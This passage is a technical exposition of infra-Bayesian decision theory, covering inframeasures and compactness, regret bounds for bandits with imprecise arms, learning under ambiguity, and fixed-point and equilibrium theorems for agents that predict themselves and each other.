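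If the underlying space $X$ is compact, the space of all inframeasures over it is compact too, but only because Appel includes a functional that assigns $+\infty$ to every payoff. This functional corresponds to the empty set of measures, and inframeasures whose values at 0 grow without limit converge to it. It is useful as the result of combining hypotheses that contradict each other, unlike the $\infty$ added to the integers, which was an action the agent couldn't take.

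The inframeasures over any Polish space also form a Polish space. Utility often lies in [0, 1], so one might define the functionals only on payoffs in that range. Appel could not determine whether these functionals always form a Polish space, because the argument that a Cauchy sequence has a limit of the right kind no longer works. Appel did prove that the space is Polish if it includes only functionals in which the mass and the constant of every minimal pair add up to 1 (a pair is minimal if lowering its constant would take it out of the set).

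On the integers, the functionals in question do form a Polish space. The payoff functions from the integers to [0, 1] form an infinite-dimensional cube, which is compact and metrizable under strict convergence. The continuous real-valued functions on any compact metric space form a Polish space under uniform distance. Uniform limits preserve concavity, monotonicity and the 1-Lipschitz property, so the functionals form a closed subset of that space and are therefore Polish too.

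Appel published the 2022 results without their 115 pages of proofs, but offered to share the proofs on request. The short arguments given here cover much of the theory on the integers, but they rely on bounded sequences having convergent subsequences there, so general Polish spaces need further arguments.

### Total ignorance about an integer

An agent that knew nothing about $n$ would value a payoff $f(n)$ at its infimum. This valuation comes from the set of all probability distributions on the integers, but it isn't an infradistribution because it lacks compact almost-support. A mixture that gives weight 0.99 to a single prior and 0.01 to the infimum isn't one either, because the payoffs $g_N$ are worth at most 0.99 under it while the constant 1 is worth 1. Kosoy and Appel describe compact almost-support as ruling out too much Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that an agent can't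 assign probabilities to.

Total ignorance is excluded only when the space is not compact. An agent that sees one of two lights at each step can be totally ignorant about the infinite sequence of lights, because the space of sequences is compact and so serves as its own almost-support.

One reason to accept the exclusion is that it limits the damage from rare mistakes. In an example from the previous section, the first observation is an integer, and policy $\pi_k$ acts wrongly only after observation $k$. Its payoffs are 0 at $k$ and 1 elsewhere, so as $k$ grows they converge strictly to 1 and, with compact almost-support, the value of $\pi_k$ tends to 1. Under total ignorance, the value is 0 for every $k$, so an agent that can examine only finitely many cases in advance would have no guarantee of coming anywhere near the best policy.

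On the other hand, an agent in an open-ended environment may have no grounds for saying that long texts are less likely than short ones. Compact almost-support forces it to set, for each $\varepsilon$, a length beyond which it will let almost nothing affect its choices. The agent doesn't need this condition to have a best policy, because the previous section's existence theorem allows any set of environments. The condition is valuable because it keeps infra-Bayesian values continuous, but that doesn't show that total ignorance is irrational.

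In many problems the agent can be ignorant about some things and not others. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) studies a learner that knows the distribution of its inputs $x$ on a Polish space, but has only a credal set of probabilities for the finitely many labels at each $x$. The set of possible joint distributions is compact under weak convergence, and some member of it attains the worst expected loss. The set is tight because all its members have the same distribution of inputs. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, some compact set of inputs has probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, and the product of that set with the set of labels is compact and has the same probability under every member. This holds even if the learner knows nothing about the labels.

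Another option is to add $\infty$ to the integers and evaluate only payoffs that converge as $n$ grows. The enlarged space is compact, so total ignorance over it is an infradistribution. For these payoffs, it gives the same values as the infimum over the integers. But a payoff that depends only on whether $n$ is even or odd has no limit, so the agent couldn't evaluate it.

### A different route through domain theory

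Domain theory is the branch of mathematics that describes computation as a series of better and better approximations. Appel's two halves of continuity are modelled on domain theory's main notion of continuity, which concerns limits from below. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) builds a theory of credal sets directly on domain theory and also allows for incomplete descriptions of events.

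Edalat and colleagues replace compactness with the weaker assumption that the space's open sets form a "countably based continuous lattice". For a metric space, this means that the space is separable and locally compact, so every point has a compact neighbourhood. The integers and the real line qualify. The space of infinite sequences of integers doesn't, because a neighbourhood of a sequence fixes only finitely many of its entries and the next one can be arbitrarily large. Their results therefore cover a single observation with infinitely many possible values, but not an infinite history of such observations. Appel's theorems do apply to the space of these histories, because it is Polish.

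### Conjunction is discontinuous even on compact spaces

Some operations on hypotheses can be discontinuous even when the space is compact. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops an idea of Kosoy's for writing infra-Bayesian hypotheses in a formal language. The length of a hypothesis in that language could then determine its prior weight, as program length does for AIXI. Here a hypothesis is a closed convex set of measures with total mass at most 1. If the set contains a measure, it also contains every smaller measure. The language interprets "and" as the intersection of two such sets and "or" as the convex hull of their union.

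On compact spaces, "or" is continuous, but "and", which takes the intersection of two hypotheses, is only upper semicontinuous with respect to set inclusion. This means the intersection can gain measures in the limit but can't lose any. For example, on [0, 1] the hypotheses "the outcome is 0" and "the outcome is $1/n$" contradict each other, so their intersection contains only the measure with no mass. As $n$ grows, the second hypothesis converges to the first, and the intersection of the first with itself is the whole first hypothesis.

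This doesn't happen on a finite set of outcomes. Suppose hypotheses $C_n$ and $D_n$ converge to $C$ and $D$, and a measure $m$ lies in both limits. Then there are measures $c_n$ in $C_n$ and $d_n$ in $D_n$ that both converge to $m$. The measure that gives each outcome the smaller of its masses under $c_n$ and $d_n$ lies in both $C_n$ and $D_n$ and also converges to $m$. The argument fails on [0, 1] because point masses at 0 and at $1/n$ are close to each other but have no mass in common.

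The difficulty remains even with finite sets, because the language also has hypotheses about hypotheses, and a finite set of outcomes has infinitely many hypotheses about it. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* reports several failed repairs. One admits upper semicontinuous operations, but then translating a hypothesis through two maps in turn can give a different result from translating it through their composition. Another widens each hypothesis, so that a hypothesis allowing an outcome also allows nearby outcomes with slightly less mass. This makes "and" continuous, but it can still increase the distance between hypotheses, and with repeated use the increase can exceed any fixed limit. For example, if each step may double the distance, ten steps may multiply it by 1,024. The version that works is a first-order language over finite sets, without hypotheses about hypotheses.

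## When does a worst-case agent learn?

A worst-case agent learns by finding out which restrictions its environment obeys. Suppose that at each step an agent can guess the next bit of a sequence, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or pass, for a reward of 1/2. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, and another is that every even-numbered bit is 1. Neither restricts the odd-numbered bits. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true could guess the even bits and pass on the odd ones, which guarantees an average of 3/4 per step in the long run. An agent that doesn't know can pass on the first two bits, learn from the second which hypothesis is true, and then do the same. It loses only 1/2 in total, even though it never learns to predict the odd bits.

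### Causal laws and infra-regret

In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, causal laws take the place of environments as the agent's hypotheses. A causal law $\Lambda$ is a map that assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of distributions over infinite histories. It comes from a set of environments, and $\Lambda(\pi)$ contains the distributions that $\pi$ produces in them. The guarantee of a policy under a law is its lowest discounted value,

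$$W_\gamma(\pi, \Lambda) = \min_{P \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

and its regret is the shortfall from the best guarantee:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi, \Lambda) = \max_{\pi'} W_\gamma(\pi', \Lambda) - W_\gamma(\pi, \Lambda).$$

If the agent has a prior over laws, its infra-regret is its average regret under that prior. Learnability is defined for a class of laws as it is for a class of environments, but with infra-regret in place of ordinary regret. A single environment is also a law, so classes with traps such as HeavenHell and its mirror image remain unlearnable.

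An environment can satisfy several laws at once. An agent with low regret under all of them earns nearly the highest reward that any of them guarantees. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that such an agent therefore takes advantage of environments that aren't hostile, to the extent that its hypotheses describe them.

### Where the proofs use finite sets

If the sets of actions and observations are finite, causal laws are continuous, which means that similar policies have similar credal sets. Suppose policies $\pi_n$ converge to $\pi$. They eventually agree with $\pi$ on every history up to any given step $T$, because there are only finitely many such histories. Once they do, $\pi_n$ and $\pi$ give the first $T$ steps the same probabilities in every environment, so their credal sets are close.

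This can fail when there are infinitely many possible observations, as it does in the section on credal sets for the policies that go wrong after only one possible first observation. Continuity also requires a distance between distributions that matches weak convergence. In total variation, two policies that first differ at step $T$ can produce distributions at the maximum distance of 1, however large $T$ is.

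Some policy minimises infra-regret, because the guarantees are continuous in the policy and the space of policies is compact. Upper semicontinuity is enough in place of continuity. With countably many observations, each guarantee is upper semicontinuous even if the laws are not continuous, and so is the average of the guarantees under the prior, because rewards are bounded. A best policy therefore still exists.

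The set of actions is harder to enlarge, but it can be infinite if it is compact. For example, we can treat every probability distribution over the original actions as an action. The environment may then respond to the distribution itself, as it might if the agent's random number generator were predictable. The new action set is a simplex, which is compact, but the environment must also respond continuously. No policy is best, for instance, if the environment gives a reward of $p$ when the agent presses a button with probability $p < 1$, but gives no reward when $p = 1$.

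Finally, suppose the class of laws is countable and learnable, and the prior gives every law positive weight. Then any family of policies that minimises infra-regret for each $\gamma$ learns the class. The proof is the same as for environments, since the regret under a law is at most the infra-regret divided by the law's prior weight. The proof uses bounded rewards and countability, but not compactness, which only ensures that an exactly optimal policy exists. Policies within $\varepsilon_\gamma$ of the lowest infra-regret also learn the class if $\varepsilon_\gamma$ tends to 0.

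### Bandits with imprecise arms

An agent can learn against an adversary in a bandit with finitely many arms. Suppose each arm has an unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks any distribution in the set each time the agent pulls the arm. An arm's guarantee is the lowest expected reward over its set. The agent can usually pull the arm with the highest average reward so far and try the others less and less often. In the long run, the arm with the best guarantee averages at least that guarantee. If another arm's average falls below that level, the agent switches, so the agent's overall average can't stay below the best guarantee.

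Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies bandits with infinitely many arms, where the arms form a compact set and the outcomes form a compact convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Each hypothesis requires the mean outcome of each arm to satisfy certain linear equations. In one example, there are three outcomes, one paying 1 and the others 0. The possible distributions over these outcomes form a triangle, and each arm restricts the distribution to a line through the triangle's centre. The line's angle is the arm's own angle plus an unknown angle $\theta$. The best arm's line is parallel to the side of the triangle where the paying outcome has probability 0. Every distribution on that line gives the paying outcome probability 1/3, whereas every other line allows a lower probability.

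Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the one with the highest guarantee. It then pulls that hypothesis's best arm until the results narrow the set down enough. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst within each hypothesis. Up to logarithmic factors, its total expected regret over $N$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C.$$

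| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D_Z$ | Dimension of the space that contains the hypotheses |
| $D_W$ | Number of independent equations each hypothesis imposes on an arm's mean outcome |
| $S$ | A number up to 1 that is small if the solutions of the equations meet the edge of the outcome set at a shallow angle |
| $R$ | A kind of condition number, large if the equations respond much more strongly to some changes in the hypothesis than to others |
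| $C$ | Difference between the highest and lowest rewards |

If $S$ is small, an average outcome can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from every possible outcome that satisfies them exactly. If there is also a positive gap $g$, the regret grows only like $(\ln N)/g$. A positive gap means roughly that playing the wrong hypothesis's best arm always produces detectably different outcomes.

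The bound doesn't depend on the number or dimension of the arms. The algorithm only pulls arms that are best under some hypothesis, so the dimension of the hypotheses limits how many arms matter. In the metric bandits discussed earlier, by contrast, the achievable regret depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the arms.

### What happens as the outcome set grows

For a finite set of $n$ outcomes, Kosoy gives another bound, in which $\sqrt{D_W \ln(n/D_W)}$ replaces $D_W^{5/6}$. This second bound grows very slowly with $n$, and the first doesn't contain $n$. But $S$ and $R$ may get worse as $n$ grows. If a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of $k$ logically independent events, $S$ is at least $1/k$, however many outcomes there are. If it fixes the probability of a single event, $S$ is 1.

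The outcome set doesn't have to be compact if the hypotheses don't depend on most of its detail. Suppose the outcomes are the positive integers, the reward lies in [0, 1] and depends only on the outcome, and each hypothesis specifies only the probability that each arm produces an even number. The agent can treat all even numbers as one outcome whose reward is the infimum of their rewards, and do the same for odd numbers. This leaves every arm's guarantee unchanged and never overstates a reward, so a regret bound for the problem with two outcomes also holds for the integers.

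Hypotheses that impose inequalities can be much harder to learn. In one of Kosoy's lower bounds, the arms are directions in $D$-dimensional space, with $D \ge 4$, and the reward is the component of the outcome in the chosen direction. A parameter tilts the hypotheses' equations so that they come close to inequalities, which confine the mean outcome to one side of a plane. If this parameter is about $1/N$, every algorithm has an average regret of at least order

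$$N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

The exponent is 0.75 for $D = 9$ and 0.98 for $D = 101$. The arms and outcomes form compact sets for every $D$, but no exponent below 1 works for all dimensions.

A low dimension is not enough either. In another of Kosoy's examples, the outcomes lie in a disc, the hypotheses lie in a plane, and $S = 1$. If $R$ can be as large as about $N^{3/2}$, the regret is proportional to $N$, so the agent learns almost nothing useful in the time it has.

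### A bound for general classes

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* covers more general classes of models, where a model assigns a credal set of observations to each action. The agent uses an estimator that forecasts the observation from each action. If the estimator's error bounds hold with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

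Here $\beta$ bounds the total distance of the forecasts from the true model's credal sets, and $\alpha$ bounds how much the forecasts overestimate the reward. The remaining term, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, is a decision-estimation coefficient. It compares a forecast with models whose credal sets lie, on average, within about $\varepsilon$ of it. The agent randomises its action to minimise the gap between the best guarantee under these models and the reward it expects from the forecast. The coefficient is the largest gap that remains for any forecast and any such models. It is large if models that the agent can't yet distinguish from the forecast using its data offer much better guarantees.

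If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the estimator is good, regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$. If it shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the regret bound is about $T^{3/4}$. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm has a regret bound of order $T^q$ with $q < 1$ for the whole class.

The paper's estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor who makes money if the forecasts stray from that model's credal sets, and a pessimistic bettor makes money if the forecasts are too optimistic. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can gain more than the total, so neither kind of error can accumulate indefinitely. For a finite class of $m$ models, $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2m/\delta)$, which resembles the bound $\ln(1/w)$ for Bayesian prediction.

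For an infinite class with finitely many observations, the bound becomes

$$\beta \le \min_{r > 0}\left(2 \ln \frac{2\,\mathcal{N}(r)}{\delta} + 8 T r^2\right),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(r)$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ that cover the class. If the class is totally bounded, every $\mathcal{N}(r)$ is finite, so $\beta/T$ tends to 0 for any fixed $\delta$. With finite action and observation sets, even the class of all models is totally bounded. With integer observations, it isn't. The models "the observation is always $j$" are all at the maximum distance from one another, so no finite number of small balls covers them.

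For Kosoy's linear bandits with finitely many arms and outcomes, the method improves the regret bound's dependence on the dimension of the hypotheses from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. Regret is now at most of order $D_Z (1 + 1/S) R \sqrt{D_W T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the dependence on dimension in the best bounds for ordinary linear bandits.

The paper also studies episodes of $H$ steps in a decision process with $k$ states and $m$ actions, where an adversary picks each transition from an unknown credal set. The class of these processes is infinite-dimensional because an arbitrary convex set can't be described by finitely many numbers. The agent avoids learning the credal sets in full by using simpler models. For each state, such a model specifies one recommended action and only a lower bound on the expected value of the reward plus a function of the next state. Every process in the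 original class has a simpler model that is true whenever the process is, and low regret under that model implies low regret under the process. The resulting regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{k^3 m T}$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

An earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$, but depended less strongly on the number of states. If we put both bounds on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new one is lower once $T$ exceeds $k^7 m$. For $k = 10$ states and $m = 4$ actions, that is 40 million episodes. The new bound is infinite if there are infinitely many states, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes one way to reduce the number of states by merging them and using credal sets to cover the lost detail.

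### Does ambiguity disappear with data?

Economists have asked whether an agent with a credal set eventually becomes an ordinary Bayesian. Massimo Marinacci's *Learning from Ambiguous Urns* (2002) shows that ambiguity can fade as an agent repeatedly draws from the same urn with replacement.

Compactness helps to explain when a worst-case agent learns. Suppose the urn has finitely many possible compositions, and the agent updates a closed set of priors, each of which gives every composition positive probability. The set is compact, so by the extreme value theorem the probability of the true composition has a positive minimum over the set. All the posteriors then concentrate on the truth at a common rate. If the set instead contains every prior, it includes, for each composition, a prior that gives that composition probability 1. Draws don't change this prior unless they rule the composition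 out. If the agent updates every prior in this larger set, its beliefs can remain ambiguous forever.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's *Learning under Ambiguity* (2007) allows ambiguity to persist for another reason. Their agent has a set of likelihoods as well as a set of priors over a parameter, since poorly understood factors may affect each observation differently. The agent keeps only the combinations of a prior and a sequence of likelihoods that explain the data at least $\alpha$ times as well as the best combination, for some fixed $\alpha$ up to 1.

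For example, let the chance of heads at each toss be anything between $\theta - 0.1$ and $\theta + 0.1$, with $\theta$ unknown but between 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose half the tosses land heads. For a given $\theta$, the results are most likely if the chance of heads was $\theta + 0.1$ whenever the coin landed heads and $\theta - 0.1$ whenever it landed tails. The likelihood of $2n$ tosses is then $(\theta + 0.1)^n (1.1 - \theta)^n$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.5$. If each prior puts all its weight on one value of $\theta$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent still allows values of $\theta$ between about 0.46 and 0.54 after 1,000 tosses. This range shrinks to 0.5 as the tosses continue. But however many tosses the agent sees, it still allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 on the next one.

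The test compares each explanation with the best one, which exists if the sets of priors and likelihoods are compact and the likelihood of the data is continuous. If there is no best explanation, the agent could compare with a supremum instead when $\alpha < 1$, but might have no explanation left when $\alpha = 1$. For example, if half the tosses land heads, no coin fits best in the earlier class of coins whose chances of heads are $1/2 + 1/n$, so an agent with $\alpha = 1$ rejects them all.

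An infra-Bayesian agent can learn about part of its environment while retaining ambiguity about the rest. In the opening example, it learns which law governs the even bits but retains its ambiguity about the odd bits, because its hypotheses leave them open.

### The 2026 experiments

The simulations in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* involve finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so every set in them is compact. When the agent's uncertainty was purely probabilistic, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

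In one experiment, an adversary could choose new success rates for two arms at each step, from 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and from 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees a success rate of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of rates, and some of them preferred arm 1. This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents because, according to the paper, one with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2. Another experiment used Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it already knew the whole problem and had nothing to learn.

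The agents did have something to learn in the "trap bandit", where one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7, the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of paying −1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the world being risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value.

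| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regrets fit runs of 100 steps with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Each pull of that arm then adds $0.3 - (0.7 - 10) = 9.6$ to the expected regret, so in the median risky run the infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so a median regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

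The agent's caution protected it when the Bayesian prior was badly wrong, but made it miss almost all of the available gain in safe worlds. Its regret in safe worlds grows linearly, which the paper lists as a limitation. These experiments measure regret against the best policy for the actual world. An agent that treats "safe or risky" as a single law can have low regret under that law without ever finding out whether its world is safe. A separate law for safe worlds would give it a reason to find out, but testing for a 1% risk could easily take more than 100 steps.

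### How much do the guarantees promise?

Low regret under every law in a class doesn't ensure sensible behaviour in every environment. Suppose a light is red or green at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent loses 10 when the light is red and 1 when it presses button B, but loses nothing by pressing A. Each of the agent's laws confines the chance of red to some interval at every step. One possible policy is to press B as long as the lights alternate between green and red, and to press A forever after the pattern breaks.

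This policy has low regret under all these laws. If a law keeps the chance of red well below 1, the lights are very unlikely to alternate for long. If a law lets the adversary show red nearly every time, the agent loses about 10 per step under constant red but only 6 under alternating lights, even counting the wasted presses. The adversary therefore has no reason to make the lights alternate. But if they do alternate, the agent presses B forever for no benefit.

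Adding the law "every odd-numbered light is green" fixes this. Under that law, an agent that always presses A loses at most 5 per step, while the faulty policy can lose 6. However, the agent could waste its presses on some other pattern, such as red at exactly the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1). Adding the law "the light is green at every multiple of 4 or 9" is enough to rule this out, even though it doesn't fully describe the pattern. That law allows red at two thirds of the steps, so an agent that always presses A loses at most about 6.67 per step. The square-free pattern shows red at about 61% of the steps, and a policy that presses B throughout it loses about 7.08 per step. Its regret is about 0.41 per step, so no policy that learns the enlarged class can make this mistake.

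Critics can fairly object that the general guarantees are weak unless the class contains a law close enough to the truth for each environment the agent might meet, and nobody has shown that a manageable class does. Vanessa Kosoy thinks the class probably contains a useful law that is true of the environment but leaves out much of the detail. Kosoy also argues that a uniform regret bound typically requires some limit on the complexity of the hypotheses. The covering numbers above are one such limit. Without such a limit, the agent can give complex laws less prior weight, though it may take longer to learn them.

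## Do agents that reason about themselves and each other have a consistent solution?

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose each player predicts the other perfectly and then picks the best reply. If the first chooses heads, the second chooses tails. But then the first would do better with tails, and the second would do better switching to heads, so no pair of definite choices is consistent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this game to show why two deterministic programs can't both predict each other.

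The players in matching pennies can predict each other consistently if they randomise. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second player choose heads. A pair of predictions $(p, q)$ is consistent if it belongs to the set of best replies to itself. The only such pair is $(1/2, 1/2)$, where both players are indifferent between heads and tails. This pair is called a fixed point of the best-reply map. Agents that predict themselves or each other need a fixed point, and most theorems that guarantee one assume compactness.

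### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map $f$ from a non-empty compact convex subset of $n$-dimensional space to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point $x$ with $f(x) = x$. On [0, 1] the proof is short. The function $f(x) - x$ is continuous, at least 0 at $x = 0$ and at most 0 at $x = 1$, so it equals 0 somewhere. If any one of the theorem's conditions fails, a map may have no fixed point.

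| Missing condition | Set | Map without a fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Real line | $x + 1$ |
| Closed | (0, 1] | $x/2$ |
| Convex | Circle | Quarter turn |
| Continuous | [0, 1] | 1 if $x \le 1/2$, otherwise 0 |

A player can have several best replies, so game theorists often use Kakutani's theorem instead. Suppose a map $F$ assigns to each point of a compact convex set a non-empty convex subset of that set. If $F$ has a closed graph, then some $x$ belongs to $F(x)$. A closed graph means that if $x_n \to x$, $y_n \to y$ and each $y_n$ is in $F(x_n)$, then $y$ is in $F(x)$. In 1952 Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended this theorem to locally convex spaces, which include all normed spaces and all products of real lines. For single-valued continuous maps, the extended theorem is the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem.

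### A ball with no fixed point

The sequences $x = (x_1, x_2, \ldots)$ with $|x|^2 = \sum_n x_n^2 \le 1$ form a closed, bounded and convex set, but not a compact one. Define

$$T(x) = \left(\sqrt{1-|x|^2},\; x_1,\; x_2,\; \ldots\right).$$

This map is continuous, and it sends the ball to itself because $|T(x)|^2 = (1 - |x|^2) + |x|^2 = 1$. Suppose $T(x) = x$. Then $|x| = 1$, so the first entry of $T(x)$ is 0, and therefore $x_1 = 0$. The later entries give $x_2 = x_1$, $x_3 = x_2$ and so on, so every entry is 0, which contradicts $|x| = 1$.

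Some points come close to being fixed. Let $x^N$ start with $N$ entries equal to $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, followed by zeros. Then $T(x^N)$ starts with $N + 1$ such entries, so $T$ moves $x^N$ by only $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which is 0.1 for $N = 99$. No subsequence of these points converges, whereas on a compact set some subsequence would converge to a fixed point.

The ball becomes compact if we count two sequences as close when they nearly agree in each of the first few entries. But $T$ is not continuous in this topology, because $x^N$ and $T(x^N)$ both converge to the zero sequence, while $T$ sends the zero sequence to $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. As with the existence of best policies, the theorem requires compactness and continuity in the same topology.

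Victor Klee proved in 1955 that, like the ball, every noncompact convex set in a locally convex space whose topology comes from a metric has a continuous map to itself with no fixed point. Such a set contains a path that runs on forever without approaching any point of the set. By Tietze's extension theorem, some continuous map sends the whole set onto the path and leaves each point of the path in place. Following this map with a step of length 1 along the path gives a map with no fixed point, because a fixed point would have to lie on the path, and the step moves every point there.

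The condition about the metric matters. The functions from an uncountable set to [0, 1] that are 0 except at countably many points form a convex set. This set isn't compact in the sense of open covers, because it isn't closed in the set of all functions between the same sets, but every continuous map from it to itself has a fixed point. To prove this, we start with any countable set of coordinates and repeatedly add the countably many coordinates that the map brings in. The union of these sets is a countable set $A$, and the map sends functions that vanish outside $A$ to functions that also vanish outside $A$. Those functions form a compact convex set, so the map has a fixed point by the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem.

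Klee's theorem also leaves open whether a map with no fixed point must still have nearly fixed points, meaning points it moves by arbitrarily small distances. P. K. Lin and Y. Sternfeld showed in 1985 that for Lipschitz maps from a convex set in a normed space to itself, the answer depends on whether the set is totally bounded. If it isn't, some Lipschitz map moves every point by at least the same positive distance. If the set is totally bounded but not complete, like (0, 1], a Lipschitz map may have no fixed point but must have nearly fixed ones.

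For agents, the most important set that isn't compact is the set of probability distributions on the positive integers. Suppose an agent wants to name one more than the number that a predictor expects it to name. If the predictor expects the distribution $P$, the agent's answer has the shifted distribution $S(P)$, which gives $n + 1$ the probability that $P$ gives $n$. The prediction is correct only if $S(P) = P$. Since $S(P)$ gives 1 probability 0, this requires $P(1) = 0$, then $P(2) = P(1) = 0$, and so on. The probabilities would all be 0 and couldn't sum to 1, so no distribution is a correct prediction.

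### Equilibria in games with infinitely many moves

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In 1952 Glicksberg extended the result to games with compact sets of moves and continuous payoffs. If the moves form a compact metric space, so do the distributions over them under weak convergence. These distributions also form a convex set. Because payoffs are continuous, the map from strategies to best replies has a closed graph, so the extended Kakutani fixed-point theorem provides an equilibrium.

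Glicksberg's theorem covers many games that last forever. We can treat each player's whole deterministic policy as a single move. If there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded and discounting is summable, then these policies form a compact space and the payoffs are continuous, so an equilibrium exists.

It doesn't cover the game in which two players each name a positive integer and whoever names the larger one receives 1 from the other, with no payment for a tie. Suppose the first player draws a number $n$ from any distribution $P$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, some $N$ satisfies $P(n \ge N) \le \varepsilon$, so the second player can win with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ by naming $N$. The first player therefore can't guarantee an expected payoff above $-1$. By symmetry, the second player can't hold the first player's expected payoff below 1. Since these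 two bounds differ, the game has no value.

The game has no equilibrium either. Any single distribution on the integers is tight, so the opponent can name a number beyond nearly all of it and receive a payoff close to 1. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to receive 1, but their payoffs add up to 0. The same reasoning rules out a near-equilibrium. If neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, both would receive at least $1 - \varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 1.

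Compactness without continuity isn't enough. Suppose the players instead choose numbers from $[0, 1]$, and the larger number wins, except that 1 counts as the smallest. For any distribution a player uses and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some interval $[x, 1)$ has probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the opponent can choose $x$ and win with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.

A penalty for large numbers restores an equilibrium. Suppose naming $n$ subtracts $0.1n$ from a player's payoff, whoever wins. Naming 1 never gives less than $-1.1$, while any number above 21 gives at most $-1.2$, so a player will name only numbers up to 21. The game is then finite, and Nash's theorem applies. In one equilibrium, both players choose uniformly from 1 to 20. Raising $n$ by 1 within this range adds 0.05 by turning losses into ties and 0.05 by turning ties into wins. The extra penalty of 0.1 cancels this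 gain, so all 20 numbers give the same expected payoff. Going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.05, which is less than the extra penalty. Both players expect $-1.05$, so they would both do better by agreeing to name 1.

With a cost of $c$ per unit, where $2/c$ is a whole number, the same argument gives a uniform equilibrium on the numbers up to $2/c$. As $c$ tends to 0, the probability of each fixed number tends to 0, so the equilibria do not converge to any strategy.

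The game with costs illustrates a weaker condition. Juliusz Schauder proved that a continuous map from a closed convex set in a Banach space to itself has a fixed point if all its values lie in a compact subset, even if the whole set isn't compact. For example, any weakly continuous map on distributions over the positive integers has a fixed point if every distribution it produces has a mean of at most 10, because the distributions that meet this bound form a compact convex set. The distributions that the shift $S$ produces have no upper bound on their means.

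### One compact side is enough for a minimax

In a zero-sum game, a value can exist even if only one player's strategies form a compact set. Let $f(x, y)$ be what the second player pays the first. Maurice Sion's minimax theorem (1958) states that

$$\max_{x \in X} \inf_{y \in Y} f(x, y) = \inf_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} f(x, y)$$

if $X$ is compact and convex, $Y$ is convex, $f$ is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in $x$, and $f$ is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in $y$. (A quasi-concave function is one whose values along a line segment never fall below the lower of its values at the two ends, and quasi-convex is the mirror image.) Expected payoffs are linear in each player's distribution, so they meet both of these shape conditions.

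Suppose only the first player may name $\infty$, which beats every integer. The first player's moves then form a compact set, and the payoff is continuous in them. The game has value 1, even though the second player's moves are still the integers.

Sion's theorem also connects worst-case agents with Bayesian ones. Take any set $E$ of environments with finitely many actions, countably many observations, bounded rewards and summable discounting. Let $X$ contain the probability distributions over deterministic policies, from which the agent draws one policy at the start. Let $Y$ contain the priors that give positive weight to finitely many environments in $E$. The set $X$ is compact and the value is linear on both sides, so

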